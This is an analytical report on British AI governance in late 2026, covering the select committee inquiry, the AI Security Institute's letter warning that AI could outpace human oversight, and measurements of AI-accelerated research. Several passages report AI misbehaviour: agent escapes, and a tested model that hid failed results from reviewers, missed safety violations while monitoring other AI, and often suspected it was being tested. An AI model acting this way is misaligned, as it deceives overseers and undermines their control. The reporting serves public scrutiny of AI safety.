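The committee had first asked to meet the institute in July. On 7 September it complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that nobody had confirmed the request for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026, to use its old name). According to AJ Bell, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, also asked Burnham in the Commons that month about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

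The committee invited the four companies on 22 September and published some of its likely questions in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). It asked whether companies should decide if a model was powerful enough to need independent testing, or whether the law should require a test before release. It also asked what would stop competition from lowering safety standards, and whether firms would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents. Its examples of such incidents were deception, evasion of safeguards, AI systems copying themselves without permission and signs that human control was failing. All of these could happen inside a company's laboratory, so a law that covered only breaches of British networks would not cover many of them.

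The committee's record of the session, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), lists three panels. The first included Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and runs a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project; Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher; Aengus Lynch, an AI researcher; and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist. The second included Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic, once Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street; Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI; Owen Larter of Google DeepMind; and Rob Sherman of Meta. De Zoete appeared on the third with two senior civil servants, Cat Little of the Cabinet Office and Alexandra Jones of the business department.

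A former OpenAI researcher told the MPs that AI companies were taking "catastrophically high" risks (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). The researcher also said that an Anthropic employee had considered a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity. This figure is second-hand, and it is not comparable to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, which was for human extinction. A plot could fail or be discovered. But a company would not give its keys to a security guard if it saw a one-in-twenty chance that he was planning a robbery, and AI companies are giving their systems more and more of their own research to do.

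The committee put the former employees' evidence directly to the companies. The next day, Byrne said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that the hearing had exposed "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe", and that senior officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act. Byrne wants new rules, so "disarray" may be an exaggeration, but companies that disagree about the rules are unlikely to agree on good ones voluntarily. The officials' admission was awkward for Narayan, who had promised the day before to legislate "wherever necessary".

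### The inquiry and its first report

Byrne's committee intends to keep this inquiry open, whereas most select committee inquiries end with a report. It intends to publish reports on particular subjects as it goes and return to questions that ministers or companies have not answered. It will ask for written evidence on one subject at a time. It also plans to compare the evidence on testing and incident reporting with the protections proposed in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, through which ministers were seeking powers over foreign AI companies.

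The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing. The committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, concluded that the most capable models "are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". To support a similar sentence later in the report, it cited only answers to the first two dozen questions of its oral evidence, which suggests that the claim came mainly from the former employees.

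The members found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Several concern testing. The government has no legal power to obtain a model, companies' safety claims don't have to be independently verified, and companies can release a model without producing evidence that it is safe. Others concern what happens when something goes wrong. Companies have no general duty to report incidents, the government can't order companies to stop, and victims and whistleblowers have too little protection. The committee believes voluntary co-operation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

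The first gap they identify is that nobody has defined how much risk from AI is acceptable. Britain has done this for other industries. The Health and Safety Executive has long treated a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 as the most that an industrial plant may impose on a member of the public. Hubinger's estimate averages more than 1 per cent a year, over a hundred times that limit. Even if his estimate were fifty times too high, the risk would still exceed the limit. Nobody can calculate the risk from AI as engineers do for a chemical plant, but ministers could still say what level they would refuse to accept.

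There is also a lack of controls on what companies do with a model before release, including how they train it and use it internally. A company that wants AI to speed up its research will use its best model inside the laboratory first, perhaps for months. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent an accident during that period.

The committee began with the "prize" AI offered, citing estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could raise Britain's annual productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. It argued that people would not adopt AI unless they trusted it, and that the summer's escapes had damaged trust. Narayan, who wants Britain to be an "adoption nation", had also put trust first. But the committee concluded that Britain needed new laws, while he had only left that option open.

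### The institute's letter to Burnham

Downing Street published AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November, at Burnham's request. De Zoete and the institute's research director, Nate Burnikell, signed the four-page letter. They began by observing that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, Self (2026) reports in *Burnham*. Recursive self-improvement without human involvement had therefore "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

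*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they also wrote that nobody yet knew how to make a model do what its developers wanted every time. They knew of no reliable evidence that present techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They feared that AI systems would do more of the work of developing AI, and speed it up, while people became less able to monitor those systems.

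They concluded that AI "could advance faster" than people's ability to supervise and control it, and that significant harm might follow, but they remained "highly uncertain". They gave no probability and hedged the claim enough that a reader who thought the chance was one in five could sign it. The conclusion doesn't mention extinction and is much more restrained than Coxon's resignation post in September.

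Much of the letter's credibility comes from the directors' position. They have tested the companies' models, work for the government and have no AI product to sell. They have some interest in the subject seeming important, since the institute's budget depends on it, but the companies could easily contradict a letter that exaggerated the danger.

### How AI could speed up its own development

The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at all such activities could therefore design better machines, and Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion". In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) recounts this history and asks what the "self" in self-improvement is when people and companies are still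 part of the process.

AISI's *Technical primer*, published for non-specialists on the day the letter was released, distinguishes what companies do now from "recursive self-improvement", a term it uses only for the stage at which nobody needs to intervene. Companies now use AI agents to write and run code, repair researchers' computer systems and carry out experiments. In some projects the agents also propose and test ideas, but people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The institute calls this the automation of AI research and development.

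Whether the loop leads to an explosion depends on how much each generation of AI speeds up research and how much harder the next generation is to build. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a new generation, and each one doubles the speed of its research. If the difficulty stays the same, the following generations take 6 months, then 3, then 6 weeks, and the company can build any number of generations within two years. If each generation is also twice as hard to build as the last, the two effects cancel out and every generation takes 12 months. If each is three times as hard, the following generations take 18 months, then 27, and progress slows down despite the AI's help.

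Some work also can't go faster, however clever the agents are. A large training run occupies a data centre for months. If such waiting takes up half of a project, agents that finished everything else instantly would only double its speed. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who wrote the September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), is among those who doubt that an explosion is coming. The institute accepts that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

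The figures in the letter are strong evidence that companies are handing research work over to AI. AI led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, each researcher was directing almost six eight-hour days' worth of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). Without human help, the agents completed nearly half of the research tasks that took several hours. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

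These are mostly measures of effort. Agents' hours can rise twelvefold without producing twelve times as many discoveries, because an agent may spend a day on an experiment that no researcher would have thought worth an hour. Anthropic's figure allows a rough estimate of speed. If agents took over 26 per cent of the work and did it instantly, the whole would take 74 per cent as long as before, which is about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because agents also help with the work that people lead.

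### Is AI development speeding up?

The institute's own measurements concern cyberattacks. Its researchers give a model a hacking task and see whether it can finish without help. The length of a task normally means the time a skilled person would need to complete it. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute had found the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months. The doubling time had fallen to less than five months with the newer models of February 2026, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Over a year, task length grows almost threefold if it doubles every eight months, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five.

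In April the institute had found Anthropic's Mythos much more capable of cyber offence than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). In the letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), two ministers said this mattered because the most serious attacks had depended on a few highly skilled criminals, and models were beginning to do work that used to require such expertise.

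These tests are good evidence for Narayan's decision to put cyber defence first. They also show that progress has sped up in at least one dangerous skill, but not why. The cause could be more chips, a better method or AI doing more of the research, and only the last would be a step towards recursive self-improvement.

METR, the testing organisation, tried to separate these causes at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They examined data on staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

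They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that about 80 per cent of the current speed-up came from AI. On that guess, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate if the overall pace had doubled, or to about 1.3 times if the overall pace had risen by a factor of 1.4.

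METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has one serious weakness as evidence. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Salvaggio points out that the assessment came out shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. A company in that position might want investors to hear that its research is accelerating. But METR reached its own conclusions and was free to state them, and it reported how much the estimate changed under other methods.

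The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Agents were then too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's scores made a similar jump in late 2025, perhaps simply because it benefited from the same training method a year later. If agents were the main cause, OpenAI might have sped up a second time, but nostalgebraist sees no sign of that in the index. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Its case that AI has since become the main cause depends partly on evidence that isn't public.

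### OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration

The most dramatic number came from OpenAI. A language model's pretraining consists largely of predicting the next token, a small piece of text. Its loss is the average, over all the tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is low when those probabilities are high. Researchers often express loss as perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss.

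In late November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022, all measured on the same sample of its own computer code, which it had kept out of their training. METR's staff then fitted two straight lines to the results, letting the slope change at the date that fitted best, February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

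If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 per cent a year at the earlier rate and about 17 per cent a year at the later one. Nine months at the later rate lower the loss by about 0.12, more than OpenAI had managed in the previous four years. This is remarkable because developers normally have to multiply their computing power to get each further reduction.

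| What researchers measured | Earlier pace | Later pace | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of hacking task that models can complete (AISI) | Doubles every 8 months | Doubles in under 5 months by February 2026 | More than 1.6 times |
| Anthropic's capability score (METR) | March 2024 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss (Cotra and Denain) | Falls 0.022 a year | Falls 0.156 a year from February 2026 | 7.1 times |

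Loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, so changes in loss do not show that OpenAI's models are getting cleverer seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining.

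The opposite seems to have happened in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss began to fall much faster, but that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching change in pace. On 5 December METR's researchers suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models might differ in how well they use many tokens of output, such as long written reasoning. A model could then be much better at predicting one token without being that much better at solving a problem that needs thousands of them.

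The cause of the break is also uncertain. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, solved the problem around March, and could then apply its delayed ideas and unused computing power in quick succession. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from that month as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the steep line mostly reflects a backlog of human work, and gw thinks this should be the default explanation.

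If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly again in 2027, because a backlog runs out. If AI's help with research is the main cause, the fast pace should continue or increase. The data cover only 13 models, so a few more could change the trend considerably. Anthropic's own loss curve, since published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), also falls over time, so outsiders will be able to track more than one company.

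### From speed to loss of control

Together, the measurements make it likely that AI development has sped up, and fairly likely that AI's help is one reason. This supports the first part of the institute's argument, but does not show that the process will accelerate out of control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a "naive extrapolation" from METR's figures puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and thinks that everyone would probably die if it happened that quickly. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but its estimate was for well-specified tasks, and choosing what to research is among the least well specified.

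The letter's claims about safety need different evidence. Speed matters here mainly because it leaves less time for testing. An evaluator who needs three months to test a model properly can keep up if a new model appears every six months, but falls further behind with each release if one appears every six weeks, even if no model is more disobedient than the last. The number of agents adds to the work, since about 30,000 run at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform and people have to rely on other AI systems to watch them.

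The institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that this may not work well. According to Faisal, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed records of AI behaviour, it missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of them, and in 51 per cent when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning written out before the behaviour. Plausible excuses in that reasoning may have misled it. In 85 per cent of runs the model suspected it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

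This is evidence that current oversight methods have large gaps. It is far from showing that people have lost control, since the institute's staff found the hidden failures and counted the missed violations. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

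In terms of Carlsmith's six conditions for catastrophe, the autumn's evidence strengthened the case that people will soon build very capable systems and that nobody yet knows how to make them reliably obedient. It has much less bearing on whether disobedient systems would seek power on a large scale. None of these measurements bears on whether such systems could take power from nearly all of humanity and keep it. Narayan could accept every number in the letter and still think the later "logical loops" severe, though he would find it harder to say the same of the early ones.

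### Proof that may come late

De Zoete and Burnikell also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". In OpenAI's figures, for example, the loss began to fall faster around February, but the public did not find out until late November. If models' hacking tasks doubled in length every five months, they became about three and a half times as long over that period.

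Better tests won't entirely remove the delay. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If a model can do every task in a test, researchers learn only that it is at least that good. They then have to invent harder tasks and find experts to attempt them, which takes more time as the tasks get longer.

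A sceptic can fairly object that a warning is hard to refute if its proof would arrive too late. On the institute's reasoning, ministers might have to act without the observable evidence Camrose asked for in 2023. But companies can already measure several early signs, such as the share of research that AI leads, the fall in loss and the time between generations. If those levelled off over the next year, the institute's fear would look less justified.

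Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to use such measurements as limits. Each company would promise not to train beyond an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in relying on loss. A company that had reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, or use the wait to develop better training methods and then leap ahead when the limit rose.

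*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's acknowledgement that publishing OpenAI's loss curve gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki nonetheless thought shared safety measures were more urgent. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the race towards self-improving AI as secretive, and the companies have commercial reasons to keep it so. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to release their curves, and no British law would have required them to.

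## The Prime Minister's warning and what followed

Two months after Narayan's complaint about doomerism, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI might slip out of human control. He was speaking on Monday 30 November 2026 to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons select committees question him. By Wednesday Narayan had said he was "incredibly worried" that AI might cause human extinction.

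### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

Burnham had received the AI Security Institute's letter the day before, and read two passages from it aloud. He wanted the hearing to be "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript Byrne published. In the first passage, the institute's directors said it was highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. Burnham went a little further than the passage when he added that this prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months".

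He also used his best-known phrase, "tipping point", in two ways. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. People might then not fully understand the improvements or be sure they could control them. He told the MPs that the world was already "at the tipping point". The difference matters if the metaphor is meant seriously, because a process that passes a tipping point drives itself and is hard to reverse. The institute had evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, but did not know whether the process would ever run by itself.

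On the Saturday before the hearing, Burnham had telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He asked them what they were seeing in their own research, how concerned they were about the pace, and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, within days. Downing Street published his questions but not the answers. Burnham told the MPs that some people in the industry he had heard from thought governments needed to intervene, and that "even they" were becoming worried about the acceleration.

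Burnham's account of what the companies told him is second-hand, like Coxon's account in September of what executives had told him privately. Burnham's is easier to believe, since the companies could embarrass him if he had misrepresented them, and Amodei had already said much the same in public. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept Burnham's principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of METR's evidence. Burnham replied that his proposals had come out of these conversations, which does not mean the companies had agreed to them.

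Burnham told the committee that he did not want to alarm anybody or "create a sense that all is doom". He expected AI to bring large gains in health research and productivity over the next decade, and gave Rishi Sunak credit for founding the institute. In 2023, Sunak had also taken care not to sound alarmist. Burnham warned that people could lose control of AI but did not claim that they probably would, so he was not a doomer in the strict sense. Downing Street did not mention extinction in its statement.

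### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The warning got much of its force from a cyberattack the previous week on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and benefits. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says* that people could not use important online services for pensions, universal credit or the disability benefit PIP. Burnham told the MPs that the attack was "enabled using AI tools".

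The Prime Minister's office was more careful in writing, saying that investigations were continuing and that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI. He was therefore inferring AI's involvement from the characteristics of the attack. Speed is a reasonable clue, since AI agents can look for weaknesses in many systems at once, but skilled criminals with ordinary automated tools can also work fast. The authorities had not yet determined who was responsible, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

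If Burnham was right, someone had used AI as a weapon, the kind of danger Narayan had ranked first in September. No public evidence suggests that an AI system attacked the department on its own initiative. The incident therefore supports the case for better cyber defences but has little bearing on recursive self-improvement. Burnham discussed the two together, however, and many listeners will have taken one as proof of the other.

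He also told the committee that more AI-assisted attacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. That makes the November figure more than six times the monthly average for that period. He gave no totals, so the increase could be from a handful of cases to a few dozen or from hundreds to thousands. The count also depends on victims noticing that the attacker used AI, which they may do more often when newspapers are covering AI heavily.

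The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and other financial firms, has a count that avoids this problem. In October it recorded the second-highest monthly number of cyber incidents in five years, 52 per cent more than in May 2025, the previous peak of the past 18 months. The figures cover all incidents, whether or not the attacker used AI. In late September, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of software patches. By the end of November there was some evidence of one, and Narayan's forecast of a serious breach looked more plausible than when he made it.

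### Four guardrails and a compact

Burnham wants countries to agree on four principles, which he called guardrails:

1. People keep control of AI at every level. It does what they want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham told the MPs that these experts might work inside the laboratories.
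4. Developers build AI for good purposes, such as science and medicine, and keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail can be read as either extremely strict or rather weak. The institute had just told Burnham that nobody knew how to make a model do what its developers wanted every time, so a company that took the guardrail literally could not release any of its present models. Diplomats will presumably settle for something weaker, such as a duty to monitor AI systems and be able to shut them down. Companies can already do some of this, as OpenAI showed when it stopped its agents over the summer, but the institute doubted whether they could still do it with much more capable systems.

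Independent checking is the most practical of the four because a willing company can start without waiting for a treaty, as Anthropic did with METR. But Anthropic redacted METR's report, so a government relying on it would have had to take METR's word for the most important parts. An agreement could give evaluators the right to show governments the redacted evidence in confidence.

The fourth guardrail may cause the most trouble, though it sounds the least controversial. Burnham said developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". Nobody can do that with a model whose weights anyone can download. Countries would have to restrict open release to apply the principle to the most capable models, and the G20 includes China, whose companies publish capable models openly. In October Narayan had treated open release as something Britain had to accept.

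Burnham hopes the G20's leaders will sign these principles, or something like them, as a "Manchester Compact" at the summit Britain will host in November 2027. The institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. The G20's declarations are political promises rather than law, and each government decides how far to carry them out.

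The timetable is slow compared with the danger Burnham described. If the length of hacking task that AI models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will have grown more than fivefold by the time the leaders meet in Manchester. Judging by Burnham's first four months in office, Barker (2026) thinks the timetable could change dramatically (*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*).

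### What would bind the developers

The Prime Minister also announced or promoted several domestic measures. As of 6 December, none of them required AI developers to do anything.

| Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Four guardrails and the Manchester Compact | Begin a negotiation |
| AI cabinet committee, chaired by Burnham | Organises the government's own decisions |
| £500 million in the Budget | Protects possible victims, and pays for tests that developers can still refuse |
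| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Protects possible victims by imposing duties on essential services and their suppliers |
| National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December | Protects possible victims |

The cabinet committee could still prove important. The government's position on AI law had been vague all year, partly because the subject touched several departments, and a committee under the Prime Minister can settle disagreements between them. Its remit, like Narayan's, is to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely.

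The Budget money comes on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. It has to cover frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, and Downing Street did not say how much each would get. Britain already spends far more than the United States on testing. The AI Security Institute's American counterpart has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News. But a larger budget does not guarantee access to models, and the institute already had one in September, when Anthropic withheld its latest model from organisations outside the United States.

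The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen the rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours and could face larger fines for breaking the rules. The duty to report falls on the organisation under attack, so if an escaped AI agent broke into a hospital's network, these provisions would require a report from the hospital but not from the company that had let the agent escape. Burnham's second guardrail, which is still only a proposal, is meant to make that company report it.

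The government promised an amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should cover government services. The bill as it stood therefore seems not to have covered the DWP, even though Burnham gave the department's failure as the reason for stepping up protection. Self reports that, in the meantime, Burnham ordered an investigation into the attack and a rapid review of cyber defences in every department.

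Downing Street's statement left out the strongest domestic proposal, a clause through which ministers were seeking powers to inspect and test foreign AI companies. If Parliament adds the clause to the bill and ministers use it, developers would have legal duties to the British government for the first time in this dispute. Without it, the government's programme mostly strengthens the country's defences against attacks, as Narayan recommended in September.

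### What Narayan said in December

Narayan discussed the Prime Minister's warning on Times Radio and said he was "incredibly worried" about the possibility of human extinction, according to Powell's *Ai Apocalypse* (2026), which is based on a column by the journalist Emma Brockes. 商傳媒's *英國人工智慧部長憂AI致人類滅絕 建議民眾開兩個帳戶防駭* (2026), a Taiwanese report compiled from foreign media, has the equivalent of "very worried". Lynch wrote more cautiously for the Press Association that the minister had "suggested" he was worried about the possibility.

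The evidence for a dramatic conversion is rather thin. The direct quotation is only two words long, and the reporters paraphrased the part about extinction. Lynch's word "suggested" may mean that an interviewer raised extinction and Narayan agreed that it worried him, which would be weaker evidence than if he had raised it himself. Still, three reports agree on the substance, and an AI minister who thought the fear absurd could easily have said so.

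Some coverage exaggerated the Prime Minister's words more than the minister's. 商傳媒 said Burnham had warned that the pace of AI development had already exceeded human control, but he had said only that it could.

Narayan got at least as much attention for his advice about banking. On BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme, he said he had two bank accounts and that others might consider the same "to add a bit of resilience". He also assured listeners that British banks were among the best-protected institutions in the world. Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, had made a similar suggestion to *The Times*.

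The advice is sensible as far as it goes, because a person whose main bank is offline can still buy food. But many banking brands share a licence and computer systems with a sister bank, so one failure could lock a customer out of both accounts. Slashdot's *Britons Should Open Two Bank Accounts In Case of AI Cyberattacks* (2026) relays a suggestion from LHV Bank that people check for this, choose a different card network for the second account and keep some money in it. (LHV is itself a bank and would presumably like the custom.)

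Narayan expressed fear of human extinction and recommended a second bank account and a spare debit card on the same morning. The contrast was odd, though he could hardly have given households advice about extinction. His recommendation fits the priorities he described in September, when he told Ahmed that he was "much more focused" on cybersecurity.

### A change of mind or of emphasis?

One reading is that Narayan had changed his mind. In July he called existential risk "a pretty low-probability scenario", in September he said that the "logical loops" leading to it were severe, and on 1 October PoliticsHome reported his complaint about doomerism. "Incredibly worried" suggests a different view. He also had good reason to reconsider. The institute he oversees had warned the Prime Minister in a letter that AI might outrun human control, and it had better access to the companies' models than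 almost anyone else in government.

The other reading is that his estimate of the risk had stayed about the same, but he stressed its low probability in the summer and its impact in the winter. Worry depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A parent can be incredibly worried about a one-in-a-hundred chance that a child has a fatal illness. Narayan had reasoned this way in July, when he said he took even a low probability "very seriously" because the impact would be so high.

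The new evidence could also have changed his estimate less than it seems, because it mostly concerned the early steps of the argument for extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that in September he had given those steps a 50 per cent chance and, if they happened, had given the later ones, in which the systems destroy humanity, a 2 per cent chance. His estimate of the chance of extinction would have been 1 per cent. If the letter had made him certain of the early steps, that estimate would have risen only to 2 per cent.

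Narayan would also have faced political pressure in the same direction. Ministers are expected to support the Prime Minister in public, and Burnham had given his warning two days earlier. If Narayan had told Times Radio that extinction was a remote possibility with too many logical loops, headlines would have reported a split in the government.

The minister more likely changed his emphasis than his mind, though his concern probably did grow somewhat. If he had changed his mind, he should have wanted different policies, and reports of his interviews suggest he didn't. According to 商傳媒, he said that he entered politics because Britain had failed to benefit from earlier waves of technology, and that the country should develop AI at home and build its own values into it. He had told London's entrepreneurs much the same in February. If he had come to think extinction likely, he would have needed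 to explain why he still wanted Britain to build more of the technology. The evidence for a change of mind would be stronger if he gave a probability, said which of the loops had become less severe, or called for compulsory testing.

His remark is harder to reconcile with his October complaint if he had been objecting that frightening talk was bad for the country, because he had now done some of it himself on national radio. He could still think in December that people overestimated the odds of catastrophe, if that was what he had meant.

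### Where the others stood by 6 December

On 4 December, *Politics Home* published *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026). During the autumn, the clearest divisions had been within the parties rather than between them. Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs sat on the committee that asked for new laws in November. The September letter in favour of a ban had signatories from those three parties and the SNP, and Burnham made a point of praising a Conservative predecessor. The Liberal Democrats had pressed hardest from the front bench, asking Narayan for the missing AI bill and Burnham about the institute's access to models.

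The government was also divided, or at least differed in tone. Burnham spoke of drawing a line in the sand. In the same week or soon after, his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that no single country could pass an AI law. The two positions are compatible if the line is an international agreement, but they leave open what Britain will do without one.

Byrne welcomed the Prime Minister's principles and said they echoed his own committee's report, as they do on transparency and independent verification. But the committee wanted Parliament to write such protections into law, while Burnham had offered his principles as the start of a conversation with other countries. Byrne immediately asked about Anthropic's redactions, which suggests that he did not expect the companies to comply voluntarily.

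In September, supporters of the Sobel bill had asked Burnham to back their ban on superintelligence and to use the G20 presidency to build an international agreement. He had now taken up a version of the second request. He had also moved towards their reasoning, since he now called it dangerous to automate AI research without human approval, which their bill would make a crime. His first guardrail would forbid much of what they want to forbid if governments enforced it strictly. But he proposed no offence, no penalty and no limit on how capable a system may become. A campaigner could fairly say that the Prime Minister had agreed with them about the danger but put off acting on it for a year.

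AI company leaders were generally asking for rules, at least in broad terms. Altman had called for swift regulation at a summit in India in February, according to Bernama, and Amodei wanted governments to help companies slow down together. Companies also kept telling everyone else to improve their defences. Powell reports that on Thursday 3 December they begged organisations to adopt advanced encryption, in the same week that an OpenAI model took five hours to break an encryption test that people had spent five months setting. The advice was useful, but it left possible victims to pay for their own protection, much as Narayan's bank accounts did.

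The same events gave some support to people who think the alarm is overdone. As far as anyone knew, the DWP attack was a crime committed by humans. The institute had stressed its uncertainty, and neither of the passages Burnham read out predicted extinction. The letter was about oversight, so it did not refute critics such as Merchant and Ball, who reject the extinction story altogether. However, the government's own testers now shared part of the worry, which made it harder to attribute it only to companies with products to sell or campaigners with a cause.

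Brockes wrote that the threat could not be more serious, but that it was also much less interesting than lighter entertainment news. She responded to the week's warnings by turning on Face ID for her banking apps. Rathi, by contrast, compared the threat of cyberattacks to the threat of Nazi invasion Europe faced in 1939, and quoted Sir John Anderson as saying that the period of warning before an attack "might be very short".

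### The objection from Washington

The greatest obstacle to the Manchester Compact is the American government. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation at the February summit in India, said there that the Trump administration firmly opposed global governance of AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that in September, the week Coxon resigned, the President said he had no concerns about AI causing extinction, while laboratory staff, American lawmakers and the European Union were calling for limits. Later that month, Ahmed reported that the President had called talk of AI risk a hoax and that the White House had told G20 members to keep their "hands off" new global rules.

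Burnham told the MPs that he was borrowing the word "guardrails" from Trump. This was a bold choice if he meant Trump's best-known use of the word, a September post saying that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the United States already had one. Burnham may have hoped that Trump would find a word he already used easier to accept.

Trump has made winning the AI race against China an economic and national security priority. If American companies slowed down under an agreement and Chinese companies secretly did not, the United States would give up its lead for nothing. That risk is a reason to insist on inspections before signing, and Burnham's third guardrail is about inspection. It is a weaker reason to refuse to negotiate, since China also belongs to the G20 and the United States could use negotiations to find out what checks China would accept.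 The case for racing also assumes that the winner will control what it has built, which the institute had just told Burnham nobody could promise.

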